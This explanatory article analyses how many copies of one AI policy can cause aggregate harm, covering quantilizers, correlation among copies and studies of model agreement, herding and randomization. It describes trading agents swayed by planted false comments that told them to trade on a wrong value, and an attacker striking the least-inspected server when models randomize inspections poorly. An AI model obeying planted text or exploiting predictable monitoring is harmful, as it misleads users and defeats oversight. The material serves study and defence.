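# Population-level limits and deliberate variety among copies of one AI policy

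## How harmless actions add up when one policy runs in many copies

In AI research, a policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. For today's AI agents, it is usually a trained model together with its instructions. Each running instance is a copy with its own task and inputs, and one company may run thousands or millions of copies of a policy at once. An action that is harmless when one copy takes it can do great damage when many do. For example, a bank is unaffected when one agent moves its user's savings elsewhere, but it may have to close if half a million agents do so on the same morning. This is aggregate harm, which depends on how many copies act and can't be calculated by adding up the harm each would do alone.

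Developers and regulators have four broad ways to respond. They can make the copies differ, cap the number that may take an action, penalize each copy for its share of the total harm, or monitor the total from one central point. Which of these helps depends on whether too many copies act on average, or the average is fine but the copies act on the same occasions, so that either all of them act or none do.

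Some agents already have large populations of users. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), and it took a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they now come with a $20 monthly subscription. When they launched in September 2026, the Dots all ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI has since begun to send different tasks to different models, but two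 users with the same errand would presumably still get the same model. The number of accounts is not the number of running copies, because many accounts sit idle at any moment. Still, if one Muse account in 10,000 took the same action within an hour, that action would happen 1,000 times.

### A thousand copies and one action

*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) illustrates this problem with a simplified version of "Harmless Torturers", a thought experiment by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Each of n torturers presses a button once, and each press raises the electric shock to a victim by 1,000/n volts. When n is large enough, the victim cannot feel the difference made by one more press, yet the full 1,000 volts is excruciating. Anyone who judges each press while holding all the others fixed must conclude that no press does any harm.

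A developer who tests one copy alone makes the same comparison and gets the same answer. Spiekermann's tentative solution is that an act can be wrong because of what it may cause together with other acts, so the actor has to consider what others might do. A single copy can rarely do that, since it usually has no information about how many other copies are running. The developer has that information and, unlike any single torturer, can change how all the actors behave, because a change to the policy changes every copy.

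To compare the remedies, suppose 1,000 copies of one policy each serve a different user, and each copy can take an action worth 5 units to its user. If k copies take the action, the total harm is k²/200 in the same units, so the net benefit across everyone is 5k − k²/200.

| Copies acting (k) | Total benefit | Total harm | Net result | Harm added by the last copy to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.005 | 4.995 | 0.005 |
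| 100 | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 4.995 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 9.995 |

In a test of one copy, acting brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 0.005, so the benefit is a thousand times the harm. If every copy acts on that result, the total harm cancels the total benefit. The net benefit is highest, at 1,250, when exactly 500 copies act, because each additional action adds more than 5 in harm but only 5 in benefit.

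The square in the formula comes from ordinary congestion. Suppose k agents send requests to one booking site, and each request slows the site a little, so that each agent waits a time k/200. Together they wait k²/200. The total wait grows faster than the number of agents, but there is no particular point at which the site breaks.

Other aggregate harms have a threshold. A bank with cash for 600 withdrawals can pay 600 customers but not the 601st. Spiekermann distinguishes such tipping points from harm that grows gradually, and recounts a dispute over whether the distinction matters. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that many small contributions must eventually cross some threshold, so each carries a little expected harm because it might be the one that crosses it. Julia Nefsky replied that in some cases no single addition makes a difference that anyone could feel. A bank clearly has a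 threshold, and a trial that stays below it doesn't show what happens above it, so 500 withdrawing agents would look as safe as 5.

A third sort of harm comes from one error repeated everywhere. Suppose 1,000 copies each prepare one tax return, each has a 1 in 100 chance of misreading a tax rule, and the tax office has the staff to correct 50 faulty returns. On average 10 returns will be wrong, whether the copies err independently or all together. If they err independently, the number of faulty returns hardly ever passes 25, and the office corrects them all. If they share a single misreading, then 99 times in 100 every return is right, and once in 100 all 1,000 are wrong and 950 stay wrong. The shared error overwhelms the spare capacity (inspectors, second opinions, insurance) that people built for mistakes that arrive a few at a time.

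### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A policy that stays close to ordinary human behaviour might avoid these problems, since human society already copes with what people ordinarily do. The best-developed version of that idea is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces, starts with the danger of a maximizer, a system that always takes the action with the highest score. A maximizer told to make money on the stock market would not take into account whether it causes a crash, because its score doesn't include crashes.

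A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each, for instance how likely a person would be to take it. The system ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions people might take. A rough version built with current models could draw a few hundred candidate actions from a model that imitates people, score them all, and choose one at random from the best tenth. However, *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

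The guarantee follows from the arithmetic of throwing probability away. To draw only from the top tenth, the system discards nine tenths of the probability and multiplies the remainder by ten, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. In the notation of Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, with D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer,

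Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If each action has a cost, which can be anything that is never negative, the expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the sum cannot have either. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of acting on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, as with a side effect that no one thought of. MIRI adds that Taylor proved quantilization optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

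Carey found that this bound on harm guarantees good overall performance if the human demonstrations are decent and the part of the designer's wishes that the score leaves out can make an action much worse than it looks but better only by a limited amount. If the missing part can make actions better or worse without limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed or incomplete score. In all three, the quantilizers did better by the designer's true measure than systems that maximized the score. Compared with imitation, one quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Each trial ran a single agent, so the experiments could not test for aggregate harm.

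### Why the guarantee does not cover the total

The bound applies to the expected harm of a single decision. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would take a certain action in a given situation, and the action scores in the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer then takes it 1 time in 100. Over 100,000 decisions, people would take it about 100 times and copies of the quantilizer about 1,000 times. The guarantee holds for each decision, because the action is only 10 times as likely. But if total harm grows with the square of the number of times the action is taken, the copies do about 100 times as much harm as people would, and if it grows with the cube, about 1,000 times as much.

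When there is a threshold, no ratio usefully compares people with the copies. If the threshold is 500 actions, people who decide independently will in practice never reach it, because their total will stay within a few dozen of 100, while the copies will pass it every time.

Some harms depend on a combination of actions, and the factors of 1/q multiply across the combination. Suppose a harm occurs only if two copies both choose something from the top tenth. Two independent people would do so about once in 100 pairs of decisions, while two 0.1-quantilizers would always do so. For a harm that needs n copies to act, the factor can reach 10 to the power n. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a long run of decisions by one agent has the same structure as one decision each by many copies. The stock-market crash in the abstract is an awkward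 example because a crash typically results from many sales together, and a bound on each sale does little to prevent it.

One formal fix is to have a central quantilizer choose a complete plan for all 100,000 decisions, drawing from the top tenth of the plans that 100,000 people might jointly produce. The factor of 10 would then cover aggregate harm too, but nearly all of the benefit would be lost. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the top tenth of single decisions averages about 1.75 standard deviations above an ordinary decision. In the top tenth of complete plans, the average decision is only about 0.006 standard deviations above an ordinary one, because high and low scores mostly cancel out within each plan.

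In the running example, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the population. Suppose 5 people in 100 take the action, and it ranks in the top tenth. Then about 500 of 1,000 quantilizing copies take it, which is close to the best possible number. If 2,000 copies use the same shared resource, with the same policy, q and guarantee, about 1,000 act and the net result is near zero.

### Too many copies, or copies acting together

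The problem so far has been that too many copies act on average. Copies of one policy can also do damage when the average is right. Suppose all 1,000 copies follow one shared coin flip, acting on heads and holding back on tails. The average number that act is 500, which is ideal, but the actual number is always 1,000 or 0. On heads, the harm of 5,000 cancels the benefit of 5,000. On tails, there is no harm or benefit. The expected net result is therefore 0, the same as if every copy always acted.

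Two quantities keep the cases apart. Write p for the chance that any one copy acts and n for the number of copies. The average number acting is then np, whether or not the copies move together. The correlation r measures how much more often two copies choose alike than independent choices at the same rates would; it is 0 for independent copies and 1 for copies that always choose alike. The variance of the number acting, which measures how widely the total swings around its average, is

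n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

Each copy contributes p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, which gives the factor n p(1 − p) in front. Each copy also forms a pair with each of the n − 1 others, and each pairing adds r times p(1 − p). With 1,000 copies, each copy has 999 pairings, so even a small r can greatly increase the variance.

Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective number of copies,

n/[1 + (n − 1)r],

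which is how many independent deciders would produce the same spread in the fraction that acts. For the running example, with each copy acting half the time, the formulas give these results:

| Correlation r | Effective number of copies | Typical swing around 500 (standard deviation) | Expected net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 16 | 1,248.75 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 52 | 1,236 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 159 | 1,124 |
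| 1 | 1 | 500 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice by watching two copies, because they would agree 55 times in 100, compared with 50 for independent copies. Yet it makes 1,000 copies equivalent to only about ten independent ones. A million copies with the same correlation are still equivalent to about ten, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

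How much this matters depends on how the harm grows as more copies act. When the harm grows smoothly, as k²/200, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the best result by only about a tenth. The same correlation is serious for the bank that fails at the 601st withdrawal. Independent copies that average 500 withdrawals would almost never make the bank fail, because 600 is more than six standard deviations above the average. At r = 0.1, 600 is less than two thirds of a standard deviation above the average, and if the totals follow a bell curve, the bank fails about one time in four.

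The bell curve is an assumption, and knowing r is not enough to confirm it. Suppose the copies choose independently nine times in ten and all follow the same coin flip the other time, perhaps because they have all read the same alarming headline. The correlation between any two of them is again exactly 0.1. The bank now fails only one time in 20, but whenever it does, all 1,000 customers show up at once. The effective number of copies describes the typical spread well, but estimates based on it can be badly wrong about the rare extremes that matter for a threshold.

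Excess and correlation need different remedies. When every copy always acts, the total never varies, and the only remedy is for fewer copies to act. When all the copies follow the same coin flip, lowering the chance of heads doesn't help in the running example, because the net result is 0 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The copies have to stop making the same choice together, and the simplest way to do that is for each copy to choose randomly and independently.

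The two faults can also compound. If all the copies making the 100,000 quantilizing decisions face the same situation and use the same random number to make their pick, they still take the action 1 time in 100, but all 100,000 take it at once. The expected square of the number acting is then 100 million, against about 1 million for independent quantilizers and about 10,000 for independent people. Expected harm is about 10,000 times higher than with independent people, although each copy takes the action only 10 times as often.

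### What a single model of a person leaves out

People do different things when the same news breaks, because they have different savings, obligations and tempers, and because they hear it at different times or not at all. Nobody designed these differences, but they do much to keep the totals of human actions steady. A base distribution that describes what "a person" would do can lose these differences in more than one way.

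The simplest way for a model to lose the variety found among people is to predict the most common response. Suppose that in the running example 600 people in 1,000 would act and 400 would hold back. The net result is 1,200, close to the best possible. "Act" is the best prediction for any one person, so a model that predicts what a person would most likely do will choose it every time. With 1,000 copies of that model, the net result falls to 0.

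Better prediction does not fix this and may make it worse. A very accurate model with full details of one person's situation might give one action a probability close to 1, because that person would take it. Nearly all the variety then comes from differences between people. If a developer builds the base distribution from a single representative person, random draws from it will give the same action almost every time, whatever the fraction q.

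Suppose the model reproduces the human frequencies exactly, 600 in 1,000. The copies' choices can still have any correlation from 0 to 1, because a base distribution for one decision records how often people act, not whether they act on the same days. A rate of 60 per cent fits 1,000 people who decide separately, but it fits equally well a crowd that all acts together on six days in ten. Human crowds sometimes come close to acting together, as in a bank run. The correlation can be determined only by measuring the copies' choices side by side.

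## How alike copies of one model behave

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, made such a comparison with 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. They asked 12 open questions, such as naming any city, colour or month, under three treatments. In the picking treatment, any valid answer was acceptable. In the matching treatment, participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the diverging treatment only if they gave a different one. People could win a dollar, while the models only had the rule in their instructions. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times per treatment, in separate sessions with no shared memory, and calculated how often two answers would match.

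| Pair | Picking | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

When they had no reason to match or differ, two copies of one model gave the same answer four times as often as two people. Fifty people gave about 19 different answers to a typical question, while 50 copies of Claude 4 Sonnet gave fewer than two. Copies were also much better than people at matching on purpose and much worse at differing on purpose, and no model differed as well as people did. When trying to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 per cent of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 did so 93 per cent of the time, about as often as when they were trying to match.

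These rates can be used to estimate congestion. Suppose 1,000 copies must each use one of many equally good booking sites, and k copies on one site cause a harm of k²/200 there. Summing k² over all the sites counts the pairs of copies that share a site, so the expected total harm is about 5,000 times the agreement rate. If copies chose sites as they chose cities and colours, the harm would be about 2,900 without an instruction to differ and about 1,350 with one. For 1,000 people, the figures would be about 700 and 200.

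The models' written reasoning suggests why they do badly when they have to give different answers. It often included the sensible strategy of choosing something obscure, but copies that reason alike choose the same obscure answer. When the aim was to name a different month from the partner's, 30 per cent of the models' answers were September, compared with 8 per cent in an even spread.

### What made the copies less alike

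Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, did not make the models as good as people at differing. Ballestero and colleagues could vary it on ten of the models. The lowest setting raised agreement in all three treatments and the highest lowered it. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of the possible next words more even without changing their order, so a word that was much more likely than the others still tends to be chosen most often.

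Asking each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then choose one at random worked better. The models could produce long lists, so they had plenty of options, and two copies gave the same answer only 12 per cent of the time. Choosing evenly from the lists would have lowered this to about 2 per cent, so the copies still favoured some entries. When one copy had this instruction and the other had the ordinary instruction to differ, they gave the same answer 4 per cent of the time, which is the human rate.

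Each copy received a persona with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of 50 human participants. The personas made the answers more like people's, but when the aim was to differ, copies still gave the same answer more often than people did. Pairing different models lowered the rate of matching answers to 8 per cent, and adding personas to the mixed pairs did not lower it further.

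Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded, and neither change was statistically significant. Only the models that do not reason before answering became noticeably better at differing. Knowing that its partner is a copy does not give a model anything that distinguishes it from that partner, whereas a random number of its own would.

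Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025 from models that are now well behind the best. Evidence on current models is thinner. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. In 34 of the 60 combinations of model and sentence, only one word came up in 5 or more of the 100 attempts. Current models clearly still give concentrated answers, but we don't know whether they are more uniform than people on this task, because the sentences leave limited room for choice and the study did not test people on them.

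### From similar answers to correlated totals

In these experiments, every copy faced the same question and drew its answer independently. Their answers coincided because a few answers had most of the probability. Totals start to fluctuate when the shared situation changes from day to day and all the copies respond to it in the same way.

Suppose the news is alarming on half of all mornings, and 1,000 customers of the bank that can pay 600 withdrawals decide each morning whether to withdraw. If the customers decide for themselves, each withdraws with probability 0.55 on alarming mornings and 0.45 on the others. If copies of one policy decide for them, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Both populations average 500 withdrawals. The correlation is the variance of the daily probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average probability:

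- people: 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01
- copies: 0.45²/0.25 = 0.81

The people are equivalent to 91 independent deciders and the copies to 1.2. On a morning with alarming news, about 550 of the people withdraw their money and the bank survives. When the depositors are copies, about 950 withdraw and the bank fails. The copies act together even though each draws its own random number, because the news has already pushed all their probabilities of withdrawing to the same extreme.

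### Trading agents with true and false information

A more capable model might respond more sharply and consistently to the same information, which would make its copies' behavior more correlated. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect between different models by having seven of them act as stock traders. Each model traded in 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models.

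Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated remainders. Ability and whether the two models shared a developer together accounted for 47 to 58 per cent of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. Averaging the trades of more models would never reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. By the effective-number formula, even a very large mixed panel would be equivalent to about two independent traders.

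Seven models is a small sample, and the 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them. Sharing a developer made no clear difference, but at most four pairs shared one, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

In the market experiment, Ross and colleagues used copies of one model at a time. The copies traded a single stock alongside simulated traders who bought and sold at random, while the stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as copies replaced more of the random traders. When only copies traded, the price differed from the true value by an average of between 1.3 and 2.1. All the copies had a roughly accurate estimate of the stock's value, so their agreement corrected the price quickly.

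The researchers then showed every copy eight comments in every round, all falsely claiming that this estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. This time the gap grew as copies replaced random traders, until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Depending on the model, 42 to 68 per cent of orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

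This is good evidence that a population of copies can switch from stabilizing to destabilizing when its information changes. It is weaker evidence about correlation itself. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether the agents obeyed planted text. No run gave each copy different false comments, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the copies seeing the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest share of orders in the right direction, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

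Some of the similarity between agents in the market also came from their starting conditions rather than their training. They all started with the same cash and shares, so they tended to run out of one or the other at similar times. Copies that serve real users would start from more varied positions.

### Copies that see one another's choices

Copies can also become alike by watching one another. This influence needs a channel, such as a message board or a market price, and stops when someone closes it. Shared training, however, makes copies agree even in isolation, so a developer can detect its effect by running them separately on the same inputs, as Ballestero and colleagues did.

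De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of copies two options, neither better than the other. The copies started with random choices. Then, one at a time, each saw what all the others currently favoured and chose again. In groups of 50, copies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, while copies of two weaker models never did. A population that starts out independent can therefore end up behaving like the copies in the running example that share one coin flip. The tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was still strong enough for full agreement at 1,000 copies, the largest group in the study.

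Current models respond to a majority too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked their six models to choose between words and told each one that the other participants had all picked a word it chose less often on its own. If the model already used that word some of the time, the word's share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. If the word's meaning was very different from that of the model's favourite, its share did not rise. Models therefore seem to influence each other mostly towards options that training has already made plausible.

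How often a model follows a majority also depends on who the majority appears to be. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models with freely downloadable weights on questions with one right answer. The models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when it came from unlabelled participants, 16.7 per cent when the participants were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6 per cent when they were labelled as members of another group. Reasoning before answering cut the rate for unlabelled participants to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the effect of the labels.

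### Shared errors and the choice of baseline

Different models often make the same mistakes without any contact. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, as well as 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so for the leaderboards the researchers counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of these questions, against 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

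Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. This sample is far bigger than Ross and colleagues' sample, so it is better evidence on whether sharing a developer matters. Models with the same architecture also shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

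Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. But some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected many of them too, so the comparison with random rankings does not distinguish shared error from shared good judgement.

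Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turn this kind of doubt into a general objection. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) Monoculture means that many decisions come from one model or from closely similar ones. Any measurement of it depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two independent models each get half of a set of questions right. If all the questions were equally hard, the models would be right together or wrong together half the time. But suppose each model has a 9 in 10 chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 1 in 10 chance on the rest. Then they will be right or wrong together 82 per cent of the time, only because some questions are harder than others.

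When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, including how tempting each wrong option was, the correlations on the smaller leaderboard shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. The models may still be correlated, because difficulty is estimated from their own answers, and a mistake they all share makes a question look hard. OpenAI's models appeared uncorrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but correlated when the sample included other companies' models. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

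On the larger leaderboard, the models still fell into two clusters. These matched the models' origins, such as model family or contributor, better than they matched overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The finding that models with a common origin make similar errors therefore still holds, at least for that leaderboard.

The link between ability and shared error is less certain. A very accurate model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where one wrong option may look right to almost any reader. The trading study has a similar weakness because it controlled for the gap between price and value but not for the trend or the analysts' views. If more capable models interpret those more consistently, the study counts their sound judgement as correlation.

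The objection also applies to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. So three forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without favouring either outcome on any question.

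The results of Ballestero and colleagues hold up best. Their questions have no right answers, so difficulty cannot explain the agreement, and their baseline is people who answered the same questions. Jo and colleagues note that any human baseline depends on which people the researchers choose. The participants in Ballestero's study all lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. A more varied group would probably have agreed even less, which would widen the gap between people and models. The list experiment needs no human baseline because it compares the same models under two conditions. They matched 27 per cent of the time when trying to differ and 12 per cent when choosing from a list.

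How much copies agree matters to a developer worried about aggregate harm, even when the cause is unclear. If 1,000 copies misread a tax rule, the tax office receives 1,000 faulty returns, whether the mistake comes from the model's training or from a badly written rule. The cause does affect which remedy would work. Switching half the copies to another model would help if the misreading came from training, but a badly written rule would probably mislead the other model too.

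## Making each copy choose at random

A developer can remove the correlation between copies' choices without knowing what causes it. If each copy acts with a set probability and decides using a random number that no other copy sees, the copies choose independently without communicating, even though they share one policy.

In the running example, suppose each of the 1,000 copies flips its own fair coin and acts on heads. The number acting will almost always fall between 450 and 550, and the expected net result is 1,248.75. The best possible result, with exactly 500 copies acting, is barely higher at 1,250. If all the copies used the same coin flip instead, the expected result would be 0.

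### The probability has to be right as well

Random choice removes the correlation but leaves the average wherever the probability puts it. If each copy acts with probability p, the average number acting is 1,000p. The expected square of that number is the square of the average plus the variance, or (1,000p)² + 1,000p(1 − p). Putting this into the formula for the net benefit, 5k − k²/200, gives an expected net result of

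4,995 p(1 − p).

The result is highest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 the copies are just as independent, but about 900 of them act, and the result falls to 450.

A threshold means p must be chosen more carefully, because a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the bank that can pay 600 withdrawals has 1,000 customers who decide independently. If each withdraws with probability 0.55, the bank fails less than one time in 1,000. At 0.6 it fails almost half the time, and at 0.65 almost always. Independence makes the total predictable, but this helps only if the predicted total is safely below the threshold.

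Adding a little private randomness to a shared choice does little to make the copies independent. Suppose all 1,000 copies follow one shared coin, but each replaces its choice with a private coin flip 30 per cent of the time. Two copies are sure to agree only if neither has replaced its choice, so the correlation between their choices is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The copies are then equivalent to about two independent deciders, and the net result is about 640. To get within a tenth of the best result, each copy would have to flip its own coin for about 68 per cent of its choices.

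### What silent coins cannot do

If the copies are identical and receive the same inputs, they need some randomness to do different things. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved this in 1980 for networks of processors with nothing to tell them apart. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, built on that result with small neural networks and a game that two agents win only by choosing different actions. Two agents flipping private coins would succeed half the time. The researchers instead had each agent draw and announce a random number, and the ranking of the numbers determined who did what. Pairs using this method succeeded every time, but agents trained in pairs failed when three of them had to choose three different actions.

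In the running example, one round of announcements would let the 500 copies with the lowest numbers act, for a net result of exactly 1,250. That is only 1.25 more than private coins achieve, so a large population facing gradual harm loses almost nothing by not communicating.

The loss is much larger when a few copies divide up a short list. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers two copies that have to take eight targets between them, one each per turn, without choosing the same one. If both draw from the same distribution over eight targets, they clash at least an eighth of the time, whatever the distribution. Their best chance of finishing in four turns without a clash is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 per cent.

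In the experiments, two copies of one model had ten turns to take eight targets, and they differed only in a label such as "Leader" or "Follower". They took all eight in 41 per cent of trials with an ordinary prompt to reason and then act, and in 99 per cent when told to work out a division of labour from the labels and the visible scene. Random choice hurt when both copies had to pick the same target, and raising the temperature lowered their success.

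### Why language models make poor dice

A language model already picks its words partly by chance, but its probabilities seldom match the ones a task calls for. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to choose which of four servers to inspect, giving each server an equal chance, and repeated this 1,024 times per model. An attacker who always strikes the least-inspected server would succeed between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the time against these models, compared with 75 per cent if inspections were spread evenly.

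Strong models could explain that an even spread was best but still failed to produce one. Changing the temperature did not fix this, just as it did not make the copies in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment differ from one another as well as people did. With its reasoning switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3 model gave 42 every time it was asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Models that developers had not yet trained as assistants spread probability much more evenly across the digits 0 to 9, so later training may well make the problem worse.

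Several tricks help only partly. For example, a model can first write a random-looking string and convert it into a choice, but these strings repeat patterns, which makes the choices biased and correlated, according to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026). *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models simulate nearly even coin tosses when prompted in one language and badly lopsided ones when prompted in another.

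Copies that use code to choose at random may still not choose independently. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run a short program, the results were the same every time, probably because the computing environment always started its random number generator from the same seed. A thousand copies using such an environment would in effect all get the same draw. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but draws made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. This is a problem for copies reacting to the same news, because they need independence most when they draw at nearly the same time.

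The models were much better at using randomness than at producing it. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more reliably used it to pick from a list so that each item was equally likely.

### Groups of four aiming at one third

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, examined what happens when copies have to find their own source of randomness. Each copy chose whether to participate in an unspecified activity, without communicating. The group's goal was for the fraction participating to be as close as possible to a target, and its loss was the squared difference between the two. For n copies that participate independently with probability p, and a target t, the expected loss is

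p(1 − p)/n + (p − t)².

When each of n copies participates with probability p and the target share is t, chance variation adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected loss, and a wrong average adds (p − t)². With four copies and both p and t equal to one third, the expected loss is 1/18, or about 0.056. If nobody participates, the loss is about 0.111. If the group could agree that exactly one member participates, the loss would be only (1/4 − 1/3)², or about 0.007, but the prompt assigned no roles.

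The main experiment varied one line of the prompt. In some groups, this line contained a random identifier, a string of 32 digits and letters like those software assigns to users and records. The researchers ran 64 groups of each kind for each model.

| What the line contained | Share participating (GPT-6 Sol / Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Unanimous groups | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% / 0% | 39% / 100% | 0.067 / 0.111 |
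| A private random number | 33% / 33% | 20% / 20% | 0.051 / 0.051 |
| A private identifier | 36% / 30% | 13% / 20% | 0.041 / 0.047 |
| One identifier shared by the group | 36% / 32% | 91% / 88% | 0.211 / 0.192 |
| Private identifiers with a common time stamp | 95% / 93% | 78% / 73% | 0.385 / 0.368 |
| *Independent choices at one third (calculated)* | 33% | 21% | 0.056 |

Earlier tests on single copies explain most of this pattern. Both models tended to read the identifier as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, though nobody had told them to. When each copy has its own random identifier, this rule in effect makes each copy choose at random with the right probability, so the group does about as well as it would with independent choices.

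When the four copies share an identifier, the same rule gives all of them the same answer. Each copy still participated about a third of the time, so a developer checking single copies would notice nothing wrong. But about nine groups in ten were unanimous, and the loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times that of independent choices, more than if no copy had ever participated. Without any identifier, copies of GPT-6 Sol were unanimous about as often as independent copies with the same participation rate, so identical prompts alone did not have this effect on that model.

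The time-stamped identifiers caused a separate failure. Identifiers in this common format begin with their creation time, so those created at the same moment share their leading digits. When identifiers created in September 2026 are read as numbers, they are all about 1/157 of the maximum, far below one third, so nearly every copy participated. The groups were unanimous about as often as independent copies would be at such high participation rates. The failure therefore came from the wrong average participation rate, and the loss was 6.6 to 6.9 times the loss from independent choices.

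The same bias can make nearly every copy take an action meant to be rare. In another test, Ezaki and colleagues set target rates between 1 in 120 and 1 in 220 and gave single copies of GPT-6 Sol time-stamped identifiers from three different dates. The copies participated 95 per cent of the time when the identifier's value was below the target and 0.5 per cent of the time when it was above. A copy with an identifier from September 2026 would therefore nearly always take an action meant for 1 occasion in 145 and almost never take one meant for 1 in 170.

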